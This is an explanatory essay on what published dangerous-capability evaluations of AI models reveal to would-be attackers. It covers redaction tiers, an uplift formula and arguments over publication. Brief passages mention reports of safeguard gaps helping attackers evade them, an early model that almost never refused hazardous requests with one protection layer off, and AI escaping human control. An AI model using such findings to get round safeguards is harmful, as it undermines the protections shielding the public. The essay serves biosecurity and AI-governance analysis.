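# What Published Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities Add to Public Knowledge, and for Whom

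## What evaluation reports publish and what they leave out

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Most leading AI developers run these tests on their new models, and so do outside groups. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tests some models before their release. An evaluation report is any published account of such a test. It can be a research paper, the release of a new set of test questions, or the safety section of a model report or system card, which is the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

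Developers use evaluation results to decide how heavily to guard a model. Their safety policies set capability levels that trigger stricter protections. Publishing the results lets outsiders check these decisions, but it also gives anyone, including would-be attackers, an account of how AI might assist an attack. What an attacker could gain depends first on what the reports contain. The fullest guidance on their contents concerns biology and chemistry, so most of the examples come from those fields.

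### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions to which the testers know the answers. They put the questions to the model, grade its replies and, ideally, compare its score with that of human experts. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, tests whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialties (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

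In a red-team exercise, specialists question the model freely, as an attacker might, to see how much harmful help they can get from it. The main result is usually a written judgment.

An uplift study needs human participants. Researchers typically divide them at random into two groups, give one group the AI model and the other only ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well the groups do on the same task. The difference in performance is the gain from using the model. The study doesn't measure what people would gain from reading a report about the model, because no participant has read one.

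Benchmarks are the cheapest of these tests to repeat. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that they made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but Ho and Berg call a good score "highly ambiguous", because answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it.

### The parts of a report

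A complete account of a dangerous-capability test would start with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what harm they intend and at which step the AI is supposed to help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, held back mainly by a lack of specialized laboratory skill.

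The report then describes the method, giving the number and format of the questions, or the number and background of the participants. It may include sample questions and a scoring rubric that lists what a good answer must include. Next it covers elicitation, the field's word for everything the testers did to get the best out of the model, such as careful prompting, extra tools or further training. It then gives the scores, a comparison with human performance, and a conclusion about risk.

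These parts vary widely in how useful they are to someone with bad intentions. A score of 56% is no help in a laboratory, but a full rubric for a hazardous task is close to an answer key. Detailed elicitation notes could also serve as advice on getting more out of the same model.

In March 2025 an industry body of AI developers sorted the parts by sensitivity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological tests has three tiers:

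| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific field; outline of the method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; ways of enhancing the model\* |
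| 3 | The developer and, where they need it, evaluators or government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities of a model\*; training data; private test sets |

The asterisks mark items whose tier can change with the result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test had exposed an exploitable flaw that could significantly raise the risk of a biological attack. The Forum's members worry about information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, and about what they call attention hazards, where a report contains nothing usable but alerts the wrong person to an idea. By default, they share an item with a wider audience only when they are highly confident that it will create neither problem. They want every benchmark report to include a single example question, but even that may have a detail, such as the name of the virus, blacked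 out.

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, approaches the same material from the side of the reader who wants to check a developer's claims. It consists of 28 criteria in six categories:

- the relevance of the test to a threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the human or other baseline
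- the interpretation of the results

It covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. Because it grades the reporting, a poor test can still earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

A developer may omit sensitive details without lowering its grade if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues include a mock sample question to show what redaction can look like. They black out the organism, the change to it and the procedure, but leave the outline of the question and note that one missing passage ran to about 600 words. A reader can judge how demanding the question is without learning how to answer it. They would also withhold, among other things, detailed accounts of how to acquire a weapon or complete a critical step of an attack, and little-known details about particular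 pathogens. A model report could therefore meet all 28 criteria and still contain none of the material that an attacker would most want.

The two schemes differ on elicitation. STREAM calls for a sufficiently detailed public description of it, whereas the Forum puts the details in its second tier, though it acknowledges that many experts would prefer to see them published.

### What developers have published in practice

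Actual reports have mostly contained less than either scheme allows. In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. They found that, except for tests using publicly described benchmarks, the reports gave too little detail for a reader to tell what the tests measured. Their main example is an uplift trial in which Anthropic had people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon with and without Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set its danger threshold at five times the score of participants who had only the internet. That score was 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. The model report did not give the range of possible scores, so it was unclear whether a score that high was possible. The rubric was not public either.

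Companies leave out some of these details deliberately, and Ho and Berg accept that some of the omissions are justified. But they doubt that information hazards are "the full story", because companies also left out facts that could hardly help an attacker, such as the missing range of scores. They also note that companies have some incentive to test lightly or report little, because bad results bring extra safety work. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released nothing on whether they tested for biological risk.

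In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) later used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and invited the companies to object to the grades before finalizing them. They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to each other, such as grading by people or by a model. At least one report met 16 of the 23 in part or in full. No single test came close to that, and the best-described one in the Gemini report met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even in part.

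No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included providing sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. For example, the Claude 4 report gave results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues could not tell from the report whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, or how technical the answers had to be.

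Other gaps could plainly have been filled without harm. The Gemini report left out human scores that were already available in the benchmarks' papers. The o3 report used an easier version of the virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Such omissions leave the public less informed about the model without keeping anything useful from an attacker. Publishing sample questions and elicitation methods is less clearly harmless, because the details a scientist needs to judge the test might also help an attacker work out what to ask for and how.

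By late 2026 some of the gaps had closed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes the harder version of the virology test and the expert scores. The model scored 55.78%, against a threshold of 31% that OpenAI set at about the level of the 80th-percentile expert. OpenAI describes each of its main biology tests at similar length. One has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing the work. OpenAI reports who helped write the questions, that each has four possible answers, that the experts' consensus answers were right 80% of the time, and that the model scored 63.33%. It also gives a second score, 90%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

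OpenAI has kept the 60 questions private, and one reason it gives for trusting the result is that a model cannot have seen them in training. That reason for secrecy would apply equally to a test on a harmless subject such as cooking. OpenAI says little about elicitation at the start of the biology chapter, beyond noting that the testers tried several methods, including different prompts and supporting software, and that the scores are a lower bound on what the model can do. It also leaves out details in the cybersecurity chapter, where it reports that the model broke into a widely used browser and an operating system but withholds the product names and how the attacks worked, because some systems may still be vulnerable to them.

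Red-team findings may be published as only a sentence or two. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to see whether short, open-ended questions could draw dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. It published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at coming up with novel threats, but withheld the specific findings, saying they might draw attention to harmful insights. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the passage. Redaction is now regular enough that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists its scope among the recent changes to the company's safety policy.

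Outside evaluators publish similar material. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes aggregate scores, comparisons with experts and a warning that the scores cover only questions the model agreed to answer, so they do not show how much help an ordinary user would get. It also describes a finding closer to the Forum's third tier. An early test version of the model, with one layer of protection switched off, almost never refused a certain class of hazardous request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every time. The public account came out in December, after the repair, when the information had lost most of its value to an attacker.

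### Who might be reading

How much any of this helps depends on who has it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are that actor's expertise, money, equipment, materials and contacts. AI can add rungs, but almost every actor already has some, so the same help may be decisive for one and redundant for another. A published document could add a rung in the same way.

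Three classes cover most of the range of actors. Novices are people without relevant training. Mid-tier groups are organized and have some trained members and some money. State programs have expert staff, government resources and their own secret knowledge.

Developers use similar but not identical distinctions. OpenAI's "High" level covers meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. The level above it, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic already treats several of its models as giving significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, and now concentrates on whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

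The public baseline for all of these actors is everything they could use without the report: scientific papers, textbooks, forums, search engines and the AI models already available. This baseline is higher than the one in the usual uplift study, where the comparison group has no access to the model being tested. Anyone who can read the GPT-6 Astra card can also question GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards in place. Assessing an evaluation report therefore means finding out what a would-be misuser would learn from it that they could not already get.

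## How to define the uplift from a document

An attacker can learn something new from an evaluation report and be no closer to hurting anyone. What counts is whether the report changes the chance that an attack succeeds. For a report *r* and an actor *a*, the counterfactual uplift is the actor's chance of success with the report, minus the chance without it:

$$U(r,a) = P(\text{success} \mid B_a \text{ and } r) - P(\text{success} \mid B_a)$$

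Here $B_a$ is everything the actor would have anyway, which is the public baseline plus the actor's own skills, money, equipment and contacts. This notation is original to this reference. If a group has a 5% chance of succeeding without the document and an 8% chance with it, the uplift is three percentage points. If the group would have found the same material in a journal in time to use it, the uplift is zero, even if the material is alarming.

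To get from one actor to society as a whole, multiply each group's uplift by the number of actors in the group ($N_g$), the attempts each makes in a year ($k_g$) and the harm done by a success ($D_g$). Adding up the groups gives the expected extra harm per year:

$$\Delta H(r) = \sum_g N_g \times k_g \times U(r,g) \times D_g$$

Risk analysts already use calculations of this form for AI models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that the steps of the attack work, and the damage. To measure what AI adds, it first estimates these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The baseline for measuring what a report adds already includes AI models.

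The formula is a simplification because it includes only a report's effect on the chance of success. A report can also change how many people try, as happens with an attention hazard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated what AI adds to nine kinds of cyberattack. It found that more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage all contributed, and that no single factor explained most of the increase. When a report changes more than the chance of success, the full calculation is the product of all four factors with the report minus their product without it.

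The totals will be rough. Murray and colleagues consulted nine cybersecurity experts, who disagreed much more about AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about its effect on probabilities. The formula is more reliable for showing which group affects the result most and which assumption would have to change to reverse it.

### Report uplift and model uplift

Uplift studies measure the gain from using a model, not from reading a report about it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls that gain harmful capability uplift and recommends that such studies also test the AI working alone.

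The uplift from a model can differ greatly from the uplift from a report about it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a future AI system that raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to about 11%, a very worrying model uplift of ten percentage points. If the developer publishes that result, reading it does not make a graduate who already uses the system any more able to make a virus. The report has uplift only if it leads someone to a model they would otherwise have ignored, or shows them how to get more out of it. A report could also have uplift when the model has none, if it includes a detailed answer key that improves an attacker's chances.

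The formula also departs from the usual units by measuring uplift as a difference rather than a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the performance of people with the AI by the performance of people without it, so that 1.0 means no gain. If people could not do the task at all unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. A ratio is a reasonable warning sign, but it is unsuitable for adding up harm. A rise in the chance of success from one in a million to five in a million and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of five, but the second produces 100,000 times as many extra successes per attempt.

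### Who already has the knowledge, and who can use it

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared a flood of fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied that bad actors could easily build their own, and two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to prove the point. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) try to establish when such a reply is sound. Their framework covers AI research in general, but it fits evaluation reports well.

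They call the critics' point "counterfactual possession", meaning that the attacker would have obtained the knowledge even without publication. They list three ways this could happen.

- **Independent discovery.** The attacker works it out alone. How likely this is depends on where the expertise and resources lie. It is generally easier to find a flaw in a piece of software than to make a scientific discovery, so an attacker is more likely to find the flaw unaided.
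- **Sharing among attackers.** One attacker works it out and passes it on, which multiplies the effect of any independent discovery.
- **Publication by others.** A different research group publishes the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe name this route and then argue that authors should ignore it.

An attacker who lacks the knowledge gains from publication only if they can absorb and apply it. The framework again divides this into three factors. Receptiveness is whether attackers will come across the work, read it and understand it, which depends partly on how the authors present it. Sufficiency is how much of what the attacker needs is in the document. At one extreme the document contains everything, and at the other the reader still needs expensive equipment and a great deal of further knowledge. Transferability is how easily knowledge meant for defense can be used for attack, as when the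 design of a detection system helps someone evade it. This last factor matters a good deal for evaluation reports, whose purpose is mostly defensive, because attackers can use a detailed account of what a safeguard failed to catch to get past it.

These pieces fit together as a multiplication, though Shevlane and Dafoe do not write it this way:

$$U = (1 - q) \times c \times v$$

Here *q* is the chance that the actor would get the knowledge anyway, *c* is the chance that an actor without it would find and understand the report, and *v* is how much having the knowledge raises the chance of success. Sufficiency and transferability both affect *v*. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of groups of a certain kind would have worked out the content themselves, 80% of the rest would find and understand the report, and having the knowledge raises the chance of success by five percentage points.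 The average uplift is then 0.75 × 0.8 × 5, or three percentage points. The uplift is zero if *q* is 1 or if either *c* or *v* is zero.

More capable actors are better at understanding and applying what they read, so *c* and *v* tend to rise with capability. But these actors are also more likely to have found the knowledge without the publication, so 1 − *q* falls. The product is largest at intermediate levels of capability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

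The zone's position depends on how hard the knowledge is to discover and to use. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. Even very capable attackers could not have made it themselves, so the zone extends upward to include them. In the "script kiddie" case, named after hackers who run attack programs that other people wrote, using the knowledge takes almost no skill, so the zone extends down toward novices.

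Different parts of a publication can help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of an AI paper released with its code and the trained model. The scientific insight, if strong, most helps capable readers who could not quite have reached it themselves. The code most helps less capable readers, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. The trained model helps those who could not afford to train one. Similarly, in an evaluation report, a prompt that anyone can copy into a chat window can help people with little skill, much as ready-made hacking scripts do, while a new finding about how an attack could work might help only readers with a laboratory.

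The zone can also move after publication, because other people can turn a result that is hard to use into an easy tool. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that the model's text was hard to steer and so of little use for propaganda. Later models were already becoming easier to steer when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. They advise researchers to judge a paper's whole line of work, and the methods likely to grow out of it, rather than the weaknesses of a single result.

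All of this covers only the attackers' half of their framework. The other half covers what defenders gain, which depends on whether they already knew the information, how many more people would work on a fix, whether a fix exists, and what it costs to put in place. Software companies can often patch a published flaw within weeks, so disclosure tends to help there. No comparable patch exists for a pathogen that resists vaccination. A report with a positive *U* can still be worth publishing, because the uplift has to be weighed against what defenders gain.

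The research group Convergence Analysis has proposed a shorter test that needs no estimates and is based on two properties of a piece of information. Potency is how many people the information could affect, how severely and for how long. Counterfactual rarity is how few people have it or soon will. Only information that is both potent and rare calls for careful thought about whether to publish. What someone had for breakfast is rare but not potent. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent, but everyone knows it, so it makes more sense to guard uranium than to try to keep the fact secret.

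This works well as a first filter, but it leaves out absorption and treats rarity as a property of the information alone. A detail in a specialist journal may be common knowledge among virologists and unknown to everyone else. Whether a report that repeats the detail provides any uplift depends on which readers would have found it without the report, and which of them could use it.

### A small change for many people

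The following numbers are invented to show how the sum behaves. Suppose 1,000 novices, 20 mid-tier groups and 5 state programs each make one attempt a year at the same harmful project. The two publications to compare are a moderately difficult technical paper and a ready-made tool that packages knowledge the more capable actors already have.

| Invented figures | 1,000 novices | 20 mid-tier groups | 5 state programs |
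|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with neither | 0.1% | 5% | 60% |
| Chance with the paper | 0.1% | 8% | 60% |
| Chance with the tool | 0.4% | 5% | 60% |
| Extra successes a year from the paper | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Extra successes a year from the tool | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The paper follows the Goldilocks pattern. Novices cannot follow it and the state programs already knew what it says, but it raises the chance of success for each of the 20 groups in the middle by three percentage points, which adds 0.6 successes on average. The tool raises each novice's chance by only 0.3 points, but there are 1,000 novices, so it adds three successes on average, five times as many as the paper. A novice with the tool still fails 996 times in 1,000, so anyone watching a few of them try would conclude that the tool was useless.

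A change this small is also very hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a randomized trial would need roughly 4,300 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the tool raised novices' chances only to 0.16%, it would still match the paper's 0.6 extra successes, but a trial would need more than 50,000 people in each arm to detect the rise. So when a modest trial finds no effect on novices, the effect could still be large enough to matter.

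Published estimates for AI models have the same structure. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack, compared with 20 million science and engineering graduates and 200 million others. In the scenario with the more capable AI system, the share of the biologists who could make a virus rises from about 20% to 40%, which adds about 30,000 people. The share of the 200 million rises only from about 0.1% to 1%, but this adds about 1.8 million people because the group is so much larger.

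Not everyone who is capable would try, however, and Righetti assumes that the biologists are about 30 times as likely as the 200 million to make an attempt in a given year. This cuts the difference between the two groups from sixtyfold to twofold. Righetti also assumes that the AI system would double the rate of attempts among the less trained groups, which would change the number of attackers, not their skill. The results are very uncertain. The baseline estimate for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

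Differences in harm per success can also reverse the order. If a mid-tier group in the invented example would do ten times as much damage as a novice, the paper's 0.6 extra successes count for as much as six by novices, and the paper becomes twice as harmful as the tool. The example also assumes that the state programs gain nothing. If the paper raised their chances from 60% to 65%, that would add another 0.25 successes, each perhaps far more destructive. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the calculation has to cover the whole population of wrongdoers, not just its most capable members. They are answering people who defend publication by noting that a state could do the research itself, which they grant may be true. Later sections take up the evidence on how large the changes are for each class of actor.

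### "Someone else would publish it anyway"

The third way an attacker could get the information without the document is from a rival's report. Authors use this argument most readily, since one more report seems to do no harm if a rival is about to publish the same finding. This is correct under the definition of *U*, because the rival's report is part of what the attacker would have anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should not count the chance that others will publish the same finding. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten labs have made the same finding, and each expects the other nine to publish. Each can truthfully say that its own report provides no uplift. If all ten publish for that reason, attackers get the knowledge, even though no single report made the difference.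 Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to the claim that a paper is only a small step beyond the existing literature, because many small steps can add up to a large advance.

But a single author does not decide what the whole field publishes. If nine of ten labs will publish regardless, the tenth protects nobody by withholding its report, and it gives up whatever good the report would have done. Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, describes a scientist in this position as "replacing one gamble with another", because the knowledge may come out whatever the scientist does.

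His simplest example, also with invented numbers, is a research project with a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. If no one else could do the work, going ahead would lead to an expected net loss of 2,500 lives. If there is instead an 80% chance that another team would do the same work, abstaining would still lead to an expected net loss of 2,000 lives, so going ahead would add only 500.

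The likelihood that someone else will publish reduces the expected harm of publishing but never turns it into a benefit. Even if that likelihood were 99%, going ahead with Douglas's project would still cause 25 deaths on average. The other person would also usually publish later. If the tool in the earlier example would have appeared in six months anyway, releasing it now still causes about 1.5 extra successes. And the 80% estimate usually comes from the person who wants to publish. Douglas lists self-serving bias among the reasons such calculations go wrong, and points out that following a rule may lead to better outcomes than calculating each time. So an author may do better by ignoring what others might publish, even though it affects the expected harm.

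Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a further reason for distrusting one's own judgment here. They imagine several well-meaning people who could each release something, and who each estimate its value independently and imperfectly. In one of their cases, the release is mildly harmful, and each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for beneficial. With four such people, the chance that at least one releases it is about 50%, and with ten it is above 80%. In this model, "someone else would do it" is often a correct prediction, but it is correct because someone is likely to make a mistake. An author who is keen to publish while several equally informed colleagues hold back should therefore suspect that they are the one who is mistaken.

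Fields sometimes set their own rules. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, and kept to the pause until a conference settled on guidelines the following February. They also cite a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused. Where no such agreement exists, they suggest that an author imagine a majority vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if the vote would pass. But an agreement within one country does not bind researchers in another, and an imagined vote is only as reliable as the author's guess about what others think.

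Developers of leading AI models are better placed than most authors to act together, because there are few of them and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers are already an attempt at a common rule. But outside researchers, who are not members of the Forum, can run many of the same tests on any model open to the public.

People disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Someone deciding whether to release one report tomorrow should include in the baseline what others will publish, discounted for delay and wishful thinking. Someone asking whether developers in general should publish evaluation reports needs *r* to stand for all of those reports together. The baseline then excludes every developer's evaluation reports, but still includes the textbooks, papers, forums and AI models that would exist if nobody published evaluations. Measured this way, the ten labs' reports together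 have an uplift that none of them had singly, because the baseline for each one included the other nine.

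## The argument that reports add almost nothing

Measured against everything an attacker already has, an evaluation report may be worth nothing to anyone. The skeptical case for this has five premises:

1. The technical content behind a report is already public.
2. An attacker can get whatever is not public from the AI models themselves.
3. What is new in a report, such as scores and findings, is of no practical use.
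4. People who lack the knowledge could not use it.
5. People who could use it already have it.

The argument's conclusion is that a report gives negligible uplift to every actor, from novices to state programs. No single published text appears to make the whole case. The premises are scattered across papers, interviews and ethics statements, and most people who hold one of them were answering a slightly different question.

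The first three premises are about what a report contains, and the last two are about who reads it. In the formula *U* = (1 − *q*) × *c* × *v*, premises 1 and 2 imply that *q*, the chance that an actor would get the knowledge anyway, is close to 1. Premise 3 implies that *v*, the value of having the knowledge, is close to zero for anything the actor would not get anyway. Premise 4 implies that *c* or *v* is zero for anyone without the knowledge, and premise 5 implies that *q* is 1 for anyone who could use it.

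Taken strictly, either group of premises would be enough on its own to support the conclusion. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to find both a hazardous detail that no other source contains and a reader who lacks that detail and could use it.

### Who holds which premises

Premise 1 has the most defenders. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not provide new information" for making a bioweapon beyond what the internet already offers. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) quote this with approval in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, anyone with above-average search skills can find much, and perhaps all, of the dual-use knowledge that chatbots provide (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications).

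These comparisons are between models and the internet, so they apply only partly to reports. If a model's answers were already online, the part of a report that repeats them adds nothing new, but the report's scores and elicitation methods were not online before.

The verdict on models is also out of date, since Anthropic now treats several of its models as giving significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. That weakens the original support for premise 1 but strengthens premise 2. The more an attacker can learn from a model, the less a report about the model can add, so someone can consistently be alarmed by the models but not by the reports.

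Some researchers use a version of premise 1 to justify publishing their own work. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary web posts can appear in the answers of AI search engines. They made up a concept, posted about it on public sites, and found that 8 of 10 AI-search platforms cited the posts within seven days. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm put up 13 posts, and one platform cited one of them within an hour.

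Liu and colleagues admit that a manipulator could reuse their methods, but argue that the service is already on sale, so would-be manipulators can buy the know-how or watch others use it, and that the measurements are more useful to defenders. They add that without the measurements nobody could judge how serious the problem is. That last reason is about benefits, so it would hold even if the paper helped some manipulators. Liu and colleagues still withhold the templates they used to generate the posts.

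*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) presents a method for examining how models refuse dangerous biology questions. It justifies open publication by arguing that anyone could observe the same behavior by testing the models, which is the reasoning of premise 2.

Something like premise 3 is common in cybersecurity papers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested AI agents partly on software flaws that were not yet public, and defends publication by saying that the paper contains measurements of capability, not instructions for attacking real systems. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for whether models help with legitimate security work while refusing dangerous requests, rates misuse of the benchmark as unlikely, though it acknowledges that attackers could use the benchmark to study the limits of a model's safeguards or to practice.

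In 2023, ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, took a similar view of its own report on whether language models could carry out tasks autonomously. Its best guess was that a fuller version would have reduced risk overall and done "relatively little" to advance dangerous capabilities. It referred readers to an essay by Paul Christiano for the reasoning, and said its staff were on average sympathetic to his view but less confident.

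That reasoning is mostly about whether publishing results speeds up AI development. The argument is that people who work with the models already know what they can do, so published results mainly inform outsiders such as policymakers, and informing them is worth some acceleration. The main concern is an AI system escaping human control, with little attention to a terrorist reading the results. So it is an argument for publishing, but it doesn't establish that attackers would learn nothing.

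The closest statement of premises 4 and 5 together comes from an interview in *Anonymous answers*, a series in which 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts without naming them. Expert 9 argued that an adversary able to exploit advances in biotechnology is "probably smart enough to read and understand the relevant literature", so mentioning a theoretical possibility gives knowledgeable people no new idea. The expert added that people without the knowledge or skills could not exploit the idea, or would find it very hard.

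Expert 5 supported premise 4 by arguing that stories about building a weapon in a garage in two months leave out the years of work, the expense and the likelihood of getting caught. Peppin and colleagues likewise treat information as an early step in a long process that also requires materials, laboratories and practiced skill.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, accept premise 5 only for some adversaries. They think people can widely share easily discovered hazards if the worry is a few sophisticated adversaries, because those adversaries probably know about them already or soon will. If the worry is many unsophisticated adversaries, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, since many of them could not have made it alone. This comes close to denying premise 4.

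Other critics of secrecy make arguments that don't depend on the five premises. Expert 3 found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem biosecurity was trying to solve, because people would not spell it out. Expert 7 complained that a few people had used worries about information hazards to gain great influence, while nobody else could check their threat models for mistakes. According to Expert 5, the US government gives companies that screen DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, so the companies may not recognize the rest.

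In a 2019 essay on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe people shutting down conversations about biological risk even when the information was already available. Someone could accept such complaints about the harm secrecy does and still believe that a particular report would help an attacker.

### When the finding is the secret

The main opposing view comes from people who want more evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which Christiano co-wrote, argues that developers need to test for dangerous capabilities. It then lists four kinds of hazardous information that the testing can produce: the results themselves, the sets of test questions (on which someone else could train a model), the elicitation techniques, and any models that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous for a test.

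Their warning about results contradicts premise 3. A result could demonstrate a new offensive technology, and publishing it "could spur investment in new weapons programmes". They compare this to the 1940s, when by some accounts the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours series makes the same comparison, and would disclose information publicly only when no narrower channel would reach the people who need it.

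Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases in which a group started a biological weapons program without first needing to learn how to make a weapon. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons were useful, and started its own program. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one.

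A milder case involves an evaluation report. Auto-GPT was a popular 2023 program that had a language model pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Its creator told ARC Evals that a description of the group's tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had inspired him. He meant no harm, and ARC Evals thinks someone would soon have built a similar program anyway. But the case shows that describing a test can prompt a reader to build something like what the testers were worried about.

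The main finding of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is that models can bring people with little training up to expert level or beyond on biology tasks done at a computer. The paper acknowledges a similar risk in announcing this, which it calls an attention hazard. It defends publication by arguing that hiding the finding would slow work on governance, training and access controls.

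Expert 5 replies that exotic stories inspire attackers far more than the dull reality does, so an honest account of the obstacles should put people off. That is plausible for a report that a model fails at most of the steps, but less so for a report that a model outscores virologists.

The comparison with the atomic bomb has also weakened, because the general possibility that models could help with biological weapons is no longer a secret. Developers now announce with each major release how much their models might help. Publishing a specific, unexpected finding could still reveal something new, and OpenAI withheld its red-teamers' findings about novel threats for roughly that reason.

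A report that inspires someone to attempt an attack raises the number of attempts but doesn't change *U*. The skeptic can therefore be right about uplift for every actor and still not have answered this warning. To answer it, premise 3 would also have to cover motive, and claim that new findings neither help attackers nor inspire people to become attackers.

### If all five premises are true

Suppose that the skeptic is right on every point. It still takes several further steps to conclude that publishing is safe.

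**Actors in between.** Premises 4 and 5 seem to describe two groups, the untrained and the expert, and whether they leave out anyone in between depends on how literally they are read. Read strictly, they are the same claim, because if everyone who lacks the knowledge cannot use it, then everyone who can use it must already have it. The argument is then valid, but it assumes that the Goldilocks zone, made up of actors who could apply a finding but not discover it, is empty.

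Nobody quoted above claims that much. Expert 9 says only that a capable adversary can probably understand the literature, not that they have read it, and that an unskilled one would find an idea very hard, rather than impossible, to exploit. Neither description fits a group with a few trained members who would understand a finding but had never thought to look for it. Crawford and colleagues suspect that such cases matter. Biosecurity researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative, so they are likely to think of things that attackers would not.

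The skeptic can use premise 2 to reply that a group like this would ask an AI model. That works if the group knows what to ask, which it might learn from a report. The skeptic can also reply that there are few such groups, but then the argument depends on how much damage each could do.

Each report can add almost nothing while the whole collection adds more. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece matters less when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most.

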